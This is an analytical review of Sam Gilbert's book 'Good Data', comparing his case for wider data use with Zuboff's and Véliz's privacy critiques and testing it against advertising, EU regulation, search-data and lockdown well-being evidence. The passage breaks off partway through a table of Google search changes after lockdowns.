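# Sam Gilbert's "Good Data: An Optimist's Guide to Our Digital Future" (2021)

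## The book, its reception and the view it opposes

*Good Data: An Optimist's Guide to Our Digital Future* is a 2021 book by Sam Gilbert, a marketing executive turned policy researcher, about the data people generate when they search, shop and talk online. Gilbert argues that society gains more from using such data widely than from restricting access to it. He also argues that the theory of surveillance capitalism, the best-known critique of Google, Facebook and similar companies, misdescribes what those companies do.

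In 2014 Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, gave the name "surveillance capitalism" to an economic order in which companies take data about people's behaviour and sell predictions of what they will do. Gilbert objects that her theory frames much of the debate about technology policy and leaves out the other side. In a statement for the Bennett Institute's *New book on an optimist’s guide to our digital future* (2021), he countered that treating data as a common resource was already helping people respond to the pandemic and understand well-being better. He added that a fresh look at how power works online would show how to reform the big companies without destroying the benefits of their products.

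Gilbert came to these views through his career in business. He headed strategy and development at Experian, which compiles credit records and other consumer data, and ran consumer finance at the bank Santander. He then became the first employee and chief marketing officer of Bought By Many, a pet insurer now called ManyPets. He is now an affiliated researcher at the Bennett Institute, the University of Cambridge's centre for public policy, according to his staff page there, *Sam Gilbert*. On a human-rights podcast, The Rights Track's *An optimist's view* (2022), he said that 18 years in commercial jobs had taught him powerful techniques that companies mostly use for "quite banal goals", such as selling more trainers or more insurance. By "good data" he means the public and social potential of the data that companies use this way, and he wants governments and charities to use the techniques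 too.

Gilbert does not claim that this will happen by itself. On the podcast he used the economist Paul Romer's distinction between a child who hopes her parents will build her a tree house and a child who thinks she could build one, given tools, friends and the right tree. He identifies with the second child and calls the attitude conditional optimism. One of his conditions is that researchers and companies get access to data in ways that minimise the risk to people's privacy.

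Welbeck published the hardback on 1 April 2021, and a paperback followed in February 2022. The book's nine chapters are divided into four parts: Paranoia ("The New Oil?" and "Mind Games"), Prosperity ("Collective Consciousness", "Data Abundance" and "It's Not All About 'Us'"), Power ("Taking Over the Panopticon" and "Tech CEO Hubris") and Proposals ("Digital Legitimacy" and "Data Ethics for Big Tech"). Prosperity is the longest part, at about ninety pages. At the launch, the Bennett Institute highlighted subjects ranging from what Google searches revealed about life under lockdown to the role of Twitter hashtags, Facebook groups and YouTube in political uprisings.

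Search data means records of what people type into search engines. Publishers usually release it as totals or indexes, as Google does in Google Trends, rather than as one person's queries. Data openness is Gilbert's aim of putting more of the data that citizens, companies and governments hold into the public domain. He made it one of the main questions of *Good Data*, a talk at Jesus College, Cambridge, that November. Digital legitimacy is both the question of when a technology company's power over its users is rightful and Gilbert's framework for answering it.

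Companies that use targeted advertising choose who sees an advertisement by making inferences from people's online activity. Critics call this surveillance advertising, and Gilbert uses the same term when he answers them. In its simplest form, retargeting, someone looks at a shirt on one site and then sees an advertisement for it on another. Gilbert explained on The Rights Track that the platforms behind these advertisements combine data from several sources and run automatic auctions, in which advertisers bid to reach people who seem interested in a product. He doubts that many people mind being reminded of the shirt. Targeting is more contentious when machine-learning systems predict that people will want something they have not yet thought of.

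### Reception

The book drew little notice. Its publisher, Hachette, bills it on the page *Good Data* as a *Financial Times* business book of the month, and Gilbert's literary agent, Jonathan Conway, quotes one approving sentence from the newspaper on the page *Sam Gilbert*. Conway also quotes Rory Cellan-Jones, then the BBC's technology correspondent, who called the book "a great read" and took its message to be that too much concern for data privacy may harm people and strengthen the technology giants. Because the agent is selling the book, these extracts show that the newspaper and Cellan-Jones liked it, but not how closely either had tested its argument. NetGalley, a site that gives advance copies to reviewers, lists ratings from two members and one two-sentence review on its *Good Data* page. No academic journal appears to have reviewed the book.

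Diane Coyle, an economist and co-director of the Bennett Institute, gave the book its most considered praise. She had endorsed it for its launch, and in December 2021 she named it among her five best economics books of the year. In *The Best Economics Books of 2021*, she told King that Gilbert was a colleague. She welcomed the book as a counterweight to talk of surveillance, which she thought ignored a real trade-off between privacy and useful services. But she said she was "a bit less confident" than Gilbert that wider use of data would improve society, because there were not yet rules about who may use what data, and when. This reservation is substantial because it concerns the condition on which Gilbert's optimism depends.

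Two bloggers reached opposite conclusions about the book. Finlayson (2021), in *Good Data by Sam Gilbert*, began as a sceptic because Gilbert's own business had relied on data about social media users. She ended largely persuaded that her data could serve worthy causes, though she still wanted tighter regulation of the companies and more fact-checking on their sites. Eden, in *Book Review*, called Gilbert's book "a Bad Book" and "Rubbish". He contrasted it with two books he considered deep and scholarly, Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and Carissa Véliz's *Privacy Is Power*. Those two contain the strongest versions of the view Gilbert has to defeat.

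### Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism

Zuboff's account begins with Google's early years, to which she has no objection. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (Zuboff, 2019) describes the young company's search engine as a closed loop. Every query left a record of the user's behaviour, and engineers used these records to improve the search results. Through the better results, users got back all the value their behaviour had created, with none left over for the company to sell.

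The dot-com crash of 2001 ended this. Investors wanted revenue, and Google found a second use for its records. Until then, advertisers had chosen which search terms their advertisements would appear beside. Google now used its behavioural data to do the matching, so that each advertisement would be more relevant to the user and more valuable to the advertiser. Zuboff's term for the data used in this way is "behavioural surplus", meaning data that a company collects beyond what it needs to provide or improve a service. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. The new advertising was clearly lucrative, but these figures do not isolate the surplus's contribution, because Google was also building its automated advertising auctions in those years. Its former chief executive Eric Schmidt saw the auctions as the true nature of the business.

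On this theory, the company sells forecasts. Zuboff, in *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, a chapter of her book, uses this point to explain how Google executives can say that they do not sell personal data. The company keeps the raw data, runs it through machine-learning systems and sells the results, which in the simplest case are estimates of how likely a given person is to click on a given advertisement. The more certain such a "prediction product" is, the less the buyer risks and the more the company can sell. Gilbert's short summary of the theory on The Rights Track omits this distinction between data and predictions, saying only that companies collect data, analyse it and "then sell to advertisers".

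Businesses trade the forecasts in what Zuboff calls behavioural futures markets, where they bet on what people will do. Users are the source of the raw material, rather than the buyers, the sellers or, as a familiar slogan has it, the product. Advertisers were the first customers, but Zuboff thinks they are no more essential to the system than the Model T was to mass production. She describes Amazon's voice assistant Alexa as a device for gathering surplus inside the home, with predictions to be sold to plumbers, cleaners and restaurants. In the Harvard Gazette interview *High tech is watching you* (2019), she pointed to a ProPublica report on breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea that secretly sent usage data to health insurers, who could use it to justify paying out less. Even a good defence of targeted advertising would not cover a case like this, because the customer was an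 insurer and the patient stood to lose money.

Zuboff argues that competition then pushes companies to improve their predictions by collecting more data, and more kinds of it, from the house, the car and the body as well as the browser. Eventually they find that the surest way to predict people's behaviour is to influence it. She told the Harvard Gazette that companies learn to "tune, herd, and condition" behaviour with subtle cues, rewards and punishments that lead people towards the most profitable outcome. One example in her book is Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game whose maker charged businesses for bringing players to their premises.

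Zuboff argues that a company that quietly arranges people's choices takes away some of their "right to the future tense", meaning their ability to picture a future and commit to it. She sees two harms to democracy. People with less autonomy are worse at the moral judgement and critical thinking that self-government requires, and a few companies learn a great deal about everybody while everybody knows little about them. This is the most important part of her theory, but also the least measured. Zuboff describes a mechanism, but the damage to autonomy depends on how strongly the cues affect people, and neither the interview nor the article quantifies that effect. Gilbert questions its strength when he refers to the "theoretical power" of algorithms over individual decisions.

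Zuboff's other complaint does not depend on whether companies succeed in steering people's behaviour. She says Google understood from the start that users would probably refuse if asked for consent, so it designed its methods to escape notice. She quotes the former Google executive Douglas Edwards, who recalled that the co-founder Larry Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot" and endanger the gathering of data. Page even tried to end the company's annual conference on the year's search trends, the kind of public use of search data that Gilbert would like to see much more of. For this reason Zuboff thinks it misleading to say that privacy has been eroded. In her view, the right to decide what to disclose and what to keep secret still exists, but it has passed from the many to a few companies.

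Zuboff does not oppose digital technology itself. She holds that the digital world is easy to imagine without surveillance capitalism, and that companies hide a commercial choice when they present data collection as a technical necessity. Her remedies are public indignation, laws that go beyond existing privacy and competition law, and rival companies with a different business model. *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022), a later article, puts her political claim more starkly. It presents the two as competing institutional orders in a "death match", and traces the rise of surveillance capitalism to American democracy's failure to act.

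### Véliz and the privacy-first view

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, published *Privacy Is Power* in 2020. She is the leading advocate of what one may call the privacy-first view, which holds that nobody should collect or trade personal data beyond what a person has knowingly agreed to, even where wider use would bring benefits. The reasoning, as her title suggests, is that whoever holds data about people gains power over them, because knowledge of their habits, fears and debts makes it easier to predict, influence, exclude or blackmail them. Companies use that power to make money and governments use it to control people, so citizens who want to keep power for themselves have to keep their data to themselves.

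Véliz's most distinctive claim is that privacy is collective. Someone who sends saliva to a genetic testing company reveals facts about parents, siblings and children who never agreed to the test. Someone who lets an app read a phone's address book hands over the details of friends. Even people who appear in no records can be exposed, since a company that has learned from volunteers how two traits are linked can guess the second in anyone who shows the first. The claim is factually hard to dispute, and it weakens the usual defence that users clicked "agree", because they cannot agree on behalf of everyone their data describes. It also raises some difficulty for the privacy-first view, because a rule built on individual consent protects too little if consent cannot cover the effects on others. Véliz therefore goes beyond consent. She would end the trade in personal data altogether, as societies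 already forbid the sale of votes, and would also ban personalised advertising.

Zuboff and Véliz agree on much, including the threat to autonomy and democracy, and their opponents tend to answer them together. In *Good Surveillance?*, Gilbert (2024) lists three objections to targeted advertising: it violates privacy by collecting data covertly, exposes people to manipulation through their psychological weaknesses, and extracts value from users as if they were serfs. Zuboff and Véliz both make the first two objections. The third is closer to Zuboff's view, although she says explicitly that the companies lay claim to people's private experience, whereas industrial capitalism laid claim to their work.

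Zuboff objects to a business model, and has no objection to a company using the records of its service to improve that service. Véliz objects to any accumulation of personal data, whether by an advertising broker or a ministry, because stored data can leak, change owners or come under the control of a worse government. Different evidence therefore counts against each of them. If targeted advertisements turned out to change people's behaviour very little, Zuboff's account of how companies steer people would be much weaker, but Véliz could reply that a leaked medical record does harm without persuading anybody. If search data turned out to give early warning of epidemics, Véliz would need to explain why privacy should still come first, while Zuboff could welcome the warning and ask only why a private company should decide who receives it.

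## Is targeted advertising harmful surveillance?

Gilbert's replies to the three objections are spread across the book, his interviews and *Good Surveillance?*, his 2024 article. In the article, he mostly sets aside the privacy objection. He questions whether collecting behavioural data online is surveillance in any meaningful sense, refers readers to chapter 6 of *Good Data* for that discussion, and uses the word anyway as shorthand. He also asks readers to grant that utilitarianism, which judges practices by their consequences for everyone's welfare, is a plausible theory of ethics. Anyone who thinks that no amount of good could justify the data collection will disagree with him there.

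### Privacy and the panopticon

According to Eden's hostile review, Gilbert introduces the panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. A guard in a central tower could see into every cell, but the prisoners could not see him and had to assume that he was always looking. Eden says Gilbert then argues that Facebook is not a panopticon because users can look back. They can open Mark Zuckerberg's page and see what he has liked, and anyone with the money can aim an advertisement at him. Eden replies that Zuckerberg curates his page heavily and that countless Facebook engineers have made theirs private.

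Eden could have gone further. A Facebook page shows what its owner chose to post. The company also records what people clicked on, how long they lingered and what they did on other sites, and users cannot see its records on Zuckerberg. An advertiser who targets him with an advertisement does not learn his habits either. If Eden reports the argument fairly, it fails, because users can see one another's pages but not the company's records.

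A more promising reason to doubt the word "surveillance" is that people don't usually look at the data. Software scores millions of people in auctions that last a fraction of a second, and the advertiser gets totals. Eden says the book defends psychological targeting in roughly this way, as something companies do in aggregate and not to individuals. That fairly describes what advertisers receive, but the platform holds a record for each account, and Véliz fears these records will leak or pass to a worse government.

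Gilbert also doubts that many people mind being tracked. In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites, which came close to testing this. About a year later, the analytics firm Flurry estimated that only around a quarter of users worldwide had agreed. People lost nothing by refusing, so the figure doesn't show how strongly they felt, but it suggests that most had not wanted the tracking they previously got by default.

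### Manipulation

On the second objection, Gilbert holds that surveillance advertising "does not compromise human freedoms in serious ways", which he acknowledges is a minority view. *Social Media and Mass Empowerment* (Greene and Gilbert, 2024), a paper on the legitimacy of technology companies, also disputes the link Zuboff draws between this business model and damage to democratic institutions.

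Eden thinks the book contradicts itself by calling Facebook's targeting amazingly powerful and fears of its power overblown. But both claims could be true. Suppose one person in a thousand buys a tent after seeing an untargeted advertisement, and two in a thousand do after seeing a targeted one. Doubling sales is a spectacular result for the advertiser, yet 998 of the thousand people bought nothing. Gilbert still has to show that the second buyer wanted a tent and wasn't tricked into buying one.

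The best experiments on this come from politics. Weaker evidence is also common. *The direct democracy paradox* (2025), a paper on Swiss political advertisements, cites a positive correlation between social media advertising and candidates' success in Germany's 2021 election, but stronger candidates may have had more money to spend. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) says it is hard to prove that narrow targeting works because of this kind of confounding.

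*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow et al., 2025) reports an experiment that avoided the problem by removing political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the vote. The sample included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates, donations or turnout, either overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately. One reason may be that the presidential campaigns aimed most of their advertisements at their own supporters, often to raise money.

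In an earlier experiment, Aggarwal, Allen, Coppock and colleagues (2023) followed two million persuadable voters in five battleground states through an eight-month, $8.9 million social media campaign to persuade people against Donald Trump. Average turnout did not change. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant. Effects of this size can matter in a very close race, such as Arizona, which Biden won by 0.3 points, but they fall far short of control over voters.

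Neither experiment separates the effect of targeting from the effect of advertising. Tappin and colleagues did so in 2023, in survey experiments that *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* cites as evidence that targeting works. They used machine learning to choose which message to show each person, and the chosen messages moved opinion at least 70% more than the alternatives, which had only a small effect. The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policy issues they tested. Matching messages to several personal traits, as in the elaborate psychological profiles people fear most, was not detectably better than matching them to one.

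This evidence supports Gilbert on votes and beliefs. It is a weaker answer to Zuboff, who is as concerned with feeds, games and household devices as with advertisements. It also consists of averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people, such as the victims of scams. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) describes millions of deceptive advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that users in the EU saw billions of times. Some used AI-generated images of public figures to promote false investments. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk, but has not said how much targeting helped the scammers find their victims. Scammers need only a few replies, however, so a system that is good at finding the few people likely to respond is useful to them, just as it is to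 legitimate advertisers.

### What buyers and small firms get

The third objection is that platforms extract value from their users. Gilbert replies that users and the wider economy get a lot in return. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Even annoying ads can be good for us* (2021), he argued that targeting lets organisations spend their marketing budgets more efficiently, which helps startups and local businesses compete with large incumbents. Targeting also means that people see advertisements that suit their interests instead of generic ones for gaming websites and dating apps.

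For years, Facebook showed no advertisements to a random 0.5% of its users, which made it possible to measure how advertising affects the value people get from the site. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) asked 53,166 people, some who saw advertisements and some who didn't, how much money they would need to give up Facebook for a month, and made some of the offers real. The median answer was about $32, with no significant difference between the two groups. The researchers, some of whom worked at Meta, could rule out that advertising typically reduces Facebook's value to a user by more than about 10%. On this evidence, "serfdom" is a poor word for the arrangement. But the study compared seeing advertisements with seeing none, so it does not show whether people prefer targeted advertisements to untargeted ones.

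Targeted advertisements may not lead people to good purchases. *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2023) compared the offers in targeted advertisements that participants had seen with the results of an ordinary web search. Participants found the advertised products more relevant than random ones, as Gilbert would expect, but the products cost roughly 10% more than the alternatives from search and were more than twice as likely to come from sellers with poor ratings. Buyers who would never have thought to search may still be better off, but those who would otherwise have searched probably paid too much.

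Gilbert's claim about small firms has stronger support. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman, Shapiro and Moakler, 2025) uses a large sample of Meta's advertisers to compare the usual way of delivering advertisements, which draws on records of what people buy on other companies' sites, with delivery based on clicks inside Meta's own apps. Without the outside data, the median cost of winning one extra customer rose 37%, from $43.88 to $60.19, and small advertisers appeared to lose more than large ones. Some of the researchers came from Meta, which has an interest in the result. The experiment also took data away from some campaigns while their rivals kept it. Under a general ban, every bidder would lose the data at once, so auction prices would probably fall and the increase in cost might be smaller than 37%.

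### The transfer to the global south

Gilbert's most original reply to the charge of extraction is a calculation about Meta that develops a claim from the book. Advertisers pay far more to reach a German than an Egyptian, because the German has more to spend, yet both get the same Facebook. Only one of Facebook's ten largest national markets, the United States, is in the global north. It has 175 million users, while India has 315 million. Gilbert therefore thinks that European critics have left most of the people affected out of their moral judgments.

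To estimate the benefit, he uses Meta's 2021 worldwide revenue per user, $43.60, as a proxy for the service's value to each user. In regions where advertisers paid less than this per user, he counts the difference as a gain to users, and where they paid more, he counts it as a subsidy from users. A second table divides Meta's $71.2 billion of costs equally among all users, at $26.32 each.

| Region | Users (millions) | Revenue per user | Compared with average revenue | Compared with average cost |
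|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada | 255 | $202.12 | +$158.52 | +$175.80 |
| Europe | 411 | $70.78 | +$27.18 | +$44.47 |
| Asia-Pacific | 1,158 | $23.09 | −$20.51 | −$3.23 |
| Rest of World | 881 | $12.02 | −$31.58 | −$14.29 |

Multiplying the gaps in average revenue by the number of users in the two lower-revenue regions gives Gilbert's transfer of $51.5 billion, slightly more than the $47.8 billion the US government spent on development aid that year.

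The figure is much too high as a measure of subsidy. Average revenue includes Meta's profit, so Gilbert counts the profit Meta failed to make on poorer users as part of the subsidy. The last column of the table gives a more defensible number. Advertising revenue fell short of the cost of serving users by $3.23 a head in Asia-Pacific and $14.29 in the Rest of World region, a total of about $16.3 billion. The surplus from North America and Europe was about $63 billion. Roughly a quarter of it covered the shortfall, and Meta kept the rest as operating profit.

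Even the $16.3 billion figure depends on splitting Meta's costs equally among users. Gilbert thinks the true cost of serving the global south is higher, because Meta has invested there in cell towers and submarine cables. But Meta's costs also include research, marketing and head-office staff, which it would need even if it had no users in Egypt. Meta's annual report for 2021 lists the cost of revenue, mainly the expense of running and delivering the service, as $22.6 billion. That is about $8.40 per user, less than the $12.02 that advertisers paid in the poorest region, so on this basis there is no shortfall. The equal split looks even odder today. Meta (2026) reported costs of $51.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, up 68% from a year earlier, at a time when it was spending heavily on AI. Gilbert's method would count part of that increase as a larger subsidy to Egyptian users.

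Gilbert's definition of the global south further weakens the moral point. It covers Latin America, Asia, Africa and Oceania, so Japanese, South Korean and Australian users count among the beneficiaries. Without Asia-Pacific, the shortfall on his cost table is $12.6 billion.

Revenue is also a poor proxy for value to users, as Gilbert half concedes when he calls that value notoriously difficult to measure. Revenue reflects what advertisers will pay for someone's attention, and his whole argument depends on the fact that an Egyptian's attention sells cheaply while the service is worth just as much to her. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a median value of $32 a month, which suggests that $43.60 a year could be far too low. Gilbert's qualitative claim that advertising lets poor people use an expensive service without paying money for it is still sound, and most critics overlook it.

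Gilbert also argues that the arrangement satisfies John Rawls's difference principle, under which inequalities are just only if they most benefit the least advantaged. The difference principle alone cannot support this argument, because Rawls ranks equal basic liberties above it and does not allow a society to trade them for economic gains. Gilbert must therefore first show that targeted advertising leaves basic liberties intact, which Zuboff denies. Privacy is not on Rawls's list of basic liberties, so Zuboff would have to show that targeted advertising damages one that is, such as freedom of thought. Gilbert's appeal to Rawls also conflicts with the rest of the article, where he weighs users' freedoms against billions of dollars. A utilitarian may do this, but Rawls designed his theory to forbid it. In his later work, Rawls also declined to apply the difference principle between countries,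 although some of his followers do.

### Bans and "pay or consent"

Gilbert opposes a ban on targeted advertising because he predicts that Meta would replace it with subscriptions. He doubts that Meta's shareholders would accept contextual advertising, which matches an advertisement to the content beside it, such as hiking boots next to an article about the Alps. A flat fee at the European price of €120 to €156 a year would shut out hundreds of millions of people. Even a fee of $43.60 would be 32 times more expensive for the average Indian than for the average American, relative to income. Meta could vary the price by country, as Netflix does, from $37 a year in Pakistan to $243 in Switzerland, but Netflix is still a service for the affluent. A free version with a paid upgrade would preserve some of the benefit but be less equal than the current system. Gilbert accepts that limits on data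 collection would also give users in the global south more freedom, and asks only that lawmakers stop short of an outright ban.

The prediction is the weak part of the argument. If targeting were illegal, shareholders would have to choose among the remaining options. In a country where few people can afford a subscription, even low-paying contextual advertisements would earn more than a paywall. If only Europe banned targeting, Meta could still target advertisements in India. According to Gilbert's own table, Europe contributed about $18 billion above its costs in 2021. Without that money, Meta would still have made an operating profit of around $28 billion and would have had little reason to start charging users in Egypt.

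Europe has since tried something milder than a ban. In November 2023 Meta gave European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between consenting to personalised advertisements and paying for a version without any. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, requires a third option, a less personalised but equivalent service for people who refuse to let a company combine their data. On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million. The decision covered only March to November 2024, when users had just the first two options (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). The law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and this one was little more than 0.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, based on the figure in Euronews (2026). Meta challenged the fine at the EU's General Court in July 2025 (Crofts, 2025).

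Meta had already added a free option with "less personalised" advertisements in November 2024. Its stated aim was to keep the service free for as many Europeans as possible, the opposite of what Gilbert's prediction would suggest. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) records Meta's undertaking to present this choice properly from January 2026 and the Commission's promise to collect evidence on how many people take up the option. In its March 2026 compliance report, Meta (2026) maintained that the option goes well beyond what the law requires and said users would no longer be able to dismiss the new screens without choosing.

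Consumer groups disagree. *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), by BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, acknowledges that Meta has made some improvements, such as removing a screen that told people they were "all set" before they reached the choice that mattered. But Meta still offers the less personalised option only on a later screen, to people who have already declined to pay. It also interrupts people who choose this option with advertising breaks, though a lack of data does not make these necessary, and it probably preselects full personalisation for most existing users. BEUC wants the Commission to impose periodic penalty payments.

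Check My Ads' *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (2026), also signed by the privacy group noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, makes the same demand and says Meta is responsible for working out how to place advertisements without personal data. The signatories do not consider contextual advertising automatically safe, because AI that analyses what someone is reading may be able to exploit a weakness using very little information. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have ruled on the new screens or imposed the penalty payments.

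## What wider use of data does for health, public services and research

Gilbert's case for data goes well beyond advertising. He treats data as a shared resource that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that often becomes more valuable when combined with other data. Diane Coyle gave King the example of her own temperature, which she can interpret only if she knows what is normal for the population. If she has a fever, other people may also benefit from knowing. Véliz agrees that one person's data is relevant to others, but concludes from this that people should share less of it.

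In *Should Governments Be Data-Optimists?*, written shortly before the book came out, Gilbert accepts that data openness carries privacy risks that need responsible management, but he thinks the "huge public benefits" outweigh them. He doesn't quantify the risks or the benefits, so the argument depends on his examples.

One of Gilbert's examples is Citymapper, a journey-planning app that relies on public transport data from local governments. It shows what a company can build once public bodies release reliable data. But bus timetables contain no personal data, so the example is little help in weighing benefits against privacy.

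Opportunity Insights, a research group at Harvard, is a better test because it works with tax records. Its economists follow millions of anonymised Americans from childhood into adulthood to see which neighbourhoods help poor children earn more later. No survey could do this on the same scale. The tax records aren't released to the public, however. The researchers use them under strict controls and publish statistics about places.

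Gilbert takes his third example from Robert Colvile of the Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank. In early 2021 the UK's vaccine rollout was going well, while its contact-tracing service, Test and Trace, was widely thought a failure. Colvile thought this was because the rollout could use NHS patient records, whereas Test and Trace had to map people's social networks from scratch. The records surely helped, since the NHS could use them to find and invite the oldest and sickest patients first. But Test and Trace also had a problem that a perfect database would not have solved. Most people wanted the vaccine, whereas Test and Trace asked them to name their friends and then stay at home, often without full pay.

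### Search data as a record of needs

Gilbert is most enthusiastic about search data, because people type things into Google that they might not tell their families or doctors. For *Using Google data for policy research* (2019), he typed "I've just h" into the search box. Google, which bases its suggestions on earlier searches, offered endings that included a panic attack, a car accident and a question about what a new parent is entitled to.

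Businesses use such data to find demand that nobody is meeting. Gilbert noticed that owners of particular breeds, such as pugs and cockapoos, were searching for insurance that suited their dogs, and Bought By Many designed products for them. The hardware retailer Screwfix found that its customers used different words from those on its website, so it renamed "nailers" as "nail guns" and "outdoor lighting" as "security lighting". Gilbert says its online sales from Google searches rose tenfold with simple changes like these. Even Eden thought the book's section on this method "reasonably good".

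Health agencies can use search data to find out what the public has misunderstood. Gilbert's *In a pandemic, what use is Google?* (2020) gives the example of the 2016 Zika outbreak in Brazil. People searched heavily for microcephaly, a rare birth defect, and much less for the common symptoms. They did not search for ways to avoid infection, such as keeping away from standing water. An agency that knew this could change its advice.

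Search data can also give early warning of outbreaks. A team led by Bill Lampos at University College London built a model that predicted Covid-19 cases up to 14 days ahead, and searches about loss of smell were among its best predictors. The team could see the link by mid-March 2020, two months before Public Health England recognised the symptom. News coverage can also cause such searches, so the model adjusts for it. The search marketer Patrick Berlinquette took a simpler approach. He counted phrases like "I can't smell" but not the medical term "anosmia", which people were more likely to have picked up from the news. He got his data by bidding to advertise on those phrases, which gave him more detailed locations than Google Trends offers.

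Gilbert thinks social scientists neglect search data. His 2019 literature review found 265 peer-reviewed articles that used it, many of them about public health and very few in sociology, psychology or political science journals. He suspected that most researchers didn't know how to get the data. Social science research using search data has since grown quickly. In *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons counted 17 papers on social science topics in 2014, 40 in 2019 and 100 in 2021.

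Their review also suggests that getting the data was easier than using it well. Of 360 studies, only 35% checked whether the chosen search terms measured what the researchers wanted to measure, and only 7% checked whether a second download would give the same numbers. Four studies dealt properly with all the problems the review examined.

These problems come from the way Google Trends works. It reports a term's share of all searches in a place and period, scaled so that the highest point is 100, rather than the number of searches. It also calculates the figures from a random sample that changes daily, so the same request can produce different results on different days. Moon and Barlev (2026), in *Google search data for psychological scientists*, repeated their requests on six days and measured the agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged 0.95 for series without zeros but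 was 0.06 for series that were more than half zeros, which makes those series useless.

Google shows a zero whenever the number of searches falls below a secret privacy threshold, so a zero doesn't mean that nobody searched. This protects individuals but also limits research, because rare searches and small places disappear from the data.

Search data has an advantage over surveys on subjects people lie about. Moon and Barlev cite research by Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, who found that Barack Obama did worse than expected in 2008 in parts of the United States where people often searched for racist slurs. Stephens-Davidowitz estimated the loss at about 4% of the popular vote, which polls had largely missed. But search totals don't show why people searched, who they were or whether they were typical of the population. In September 2020 Gilbert called Google a window onto "the part of humanity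 that uses search engines", as quoted in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Search results used to explore current issues and inform policy* (2020).

The best-known failure is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu cases from 45 kinds of search, faster than official reports could. In the 2012–13 season it overestimated the peak by about a factor of two, and Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. Gilbert answers that search data complements other methods rather than replaces them. That is sensible, but it counts against his suggestion that the potential is greatest where official statistics are poor. He cites Tanzania, where searches about loss of smell implied many times more than the 509 cases reported, but without good official figures nobody could check how far off that estimate was.

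### The lockdown studies

According to the Bennett Institute, the book uses Google Trends to show that some lockdowns were good for people's well-being. Gilbert helped produce the research behind this claim.

*COVID-19 and Subjective Well-Being* (Foa, Gilbert and Fabian, 2020) tries to separate the effect of lockdowns from the effect of the pandemic. Most earlier studies had compared a survey from before the pandemic with one from during lockdown, so they could not show whether the pandemic or the lockdown had made people unhappy. The paper instead uses a weekly YouGov poll that asked about 2,000 British people which moods they had felt, and collected 99,719 responses between June 2019 and mid-June 2020. The researchers combined the moods into one index, weighting each by how well it predicted life satisfaction. The index fell sharply from 5 March 2020, the date of the first British death.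 It reached its lowest point on 26 March, three days after the government announced the lockdown, and then recovered.

To see whether the same thing happened elsewhere, they used Google Trends. They first checked which searches rose and fell with the moods that British people reported to YouGov. The correlation was strong for boredom (0.85) and moderate for stress, fear, sadness, frustration and apathy (0.44 to 0.65). Searches about positive moods did not help. Those for "happiness" included "happy birthday", perhaps because the government had told people to sing it twice while washing their hands. The researchers combined searches about the negative moods into an index, which had a correlation of 0.92 with the survey, and applied it to eight English-speaking countries.

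In every country, negative searches rose as the virus arrived and fell during lockdown. After allowing for the number of new cases and for people's tendency to return to their usual mood, the researchers associated a month of lockdown with a fall in negative mood of about 9% of its normal level. They concluded that lockdowns had been good for mental health overall. Poorer people, especially men, gained relative to everyone else, while old people, professionals and women living alone lost.

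The published version, Foa, Fabian and Gilbert's *Subjective well-being during the 2020–21 global coronavirus pandemic* (2022), is more careful. It extends the data to mid-2021, drops India and South Africa, and measures the pandemic's severity by deaths instead of cases. Negative mood was high when lockdowns began, returned to its baseline within one to three weeks, and then fell below it. Deaths had a more lasting association with low mood. A rise from zero to 10.5 daily deaths per million, as in the United States, was associated with a move from the middle of the range of negative mood to its 90th percentile. Foa, Fabian and Gilbert write that lockdowns "likely ameliorated" the harm, and acknowledge that their models can show only whether one thing helps to predict another.

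That caution is justified. Governments imposed lockdowns when outbreaks were near their worst, so some recovery would probably have followed anyway. The later models use thousands of daily observations, but from only six countries, which is too few for the usual tests of statistical significance to be reliable. In the YouGov survey, the average share of people reporting each negative mood kept rising after lockdown began, from 27.6% in March 2020 to 30.1% in April. Fear and stress fell, but boredom, frustration, apathy and loneliness rose. The overall index recovered because positive moods recovered and because it gives most weight to happiness.

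Another weakness of the international comparison is that the search index effectively leaves out loneliness, because searches about loneliness had a correlation of only 0.01 with reported loneliness. Excluding it was statistically right, but loneliness is one of the harms a lockdown is most likely to cause. In the British data, it was also one of the moods most closely linked to life satisfaction.

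Brodeur, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19, Lockdowns and Well-Being*, used the same tool and came to a gloomier conclusion. They took daily searches from nine western European countries and 42 US states up to 10 April 2020. To remove seasonal patterns, they compared the change after each lockdown announcement with the change around the same date in 2019. The table gives the results in points on Google's scale of 0 to 100.

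| Search topic | Western Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | +35.8 | +24.0 |
| Loneliness | +15.9 | +4.2 |
| Worry | +12.0 | +4.1 |
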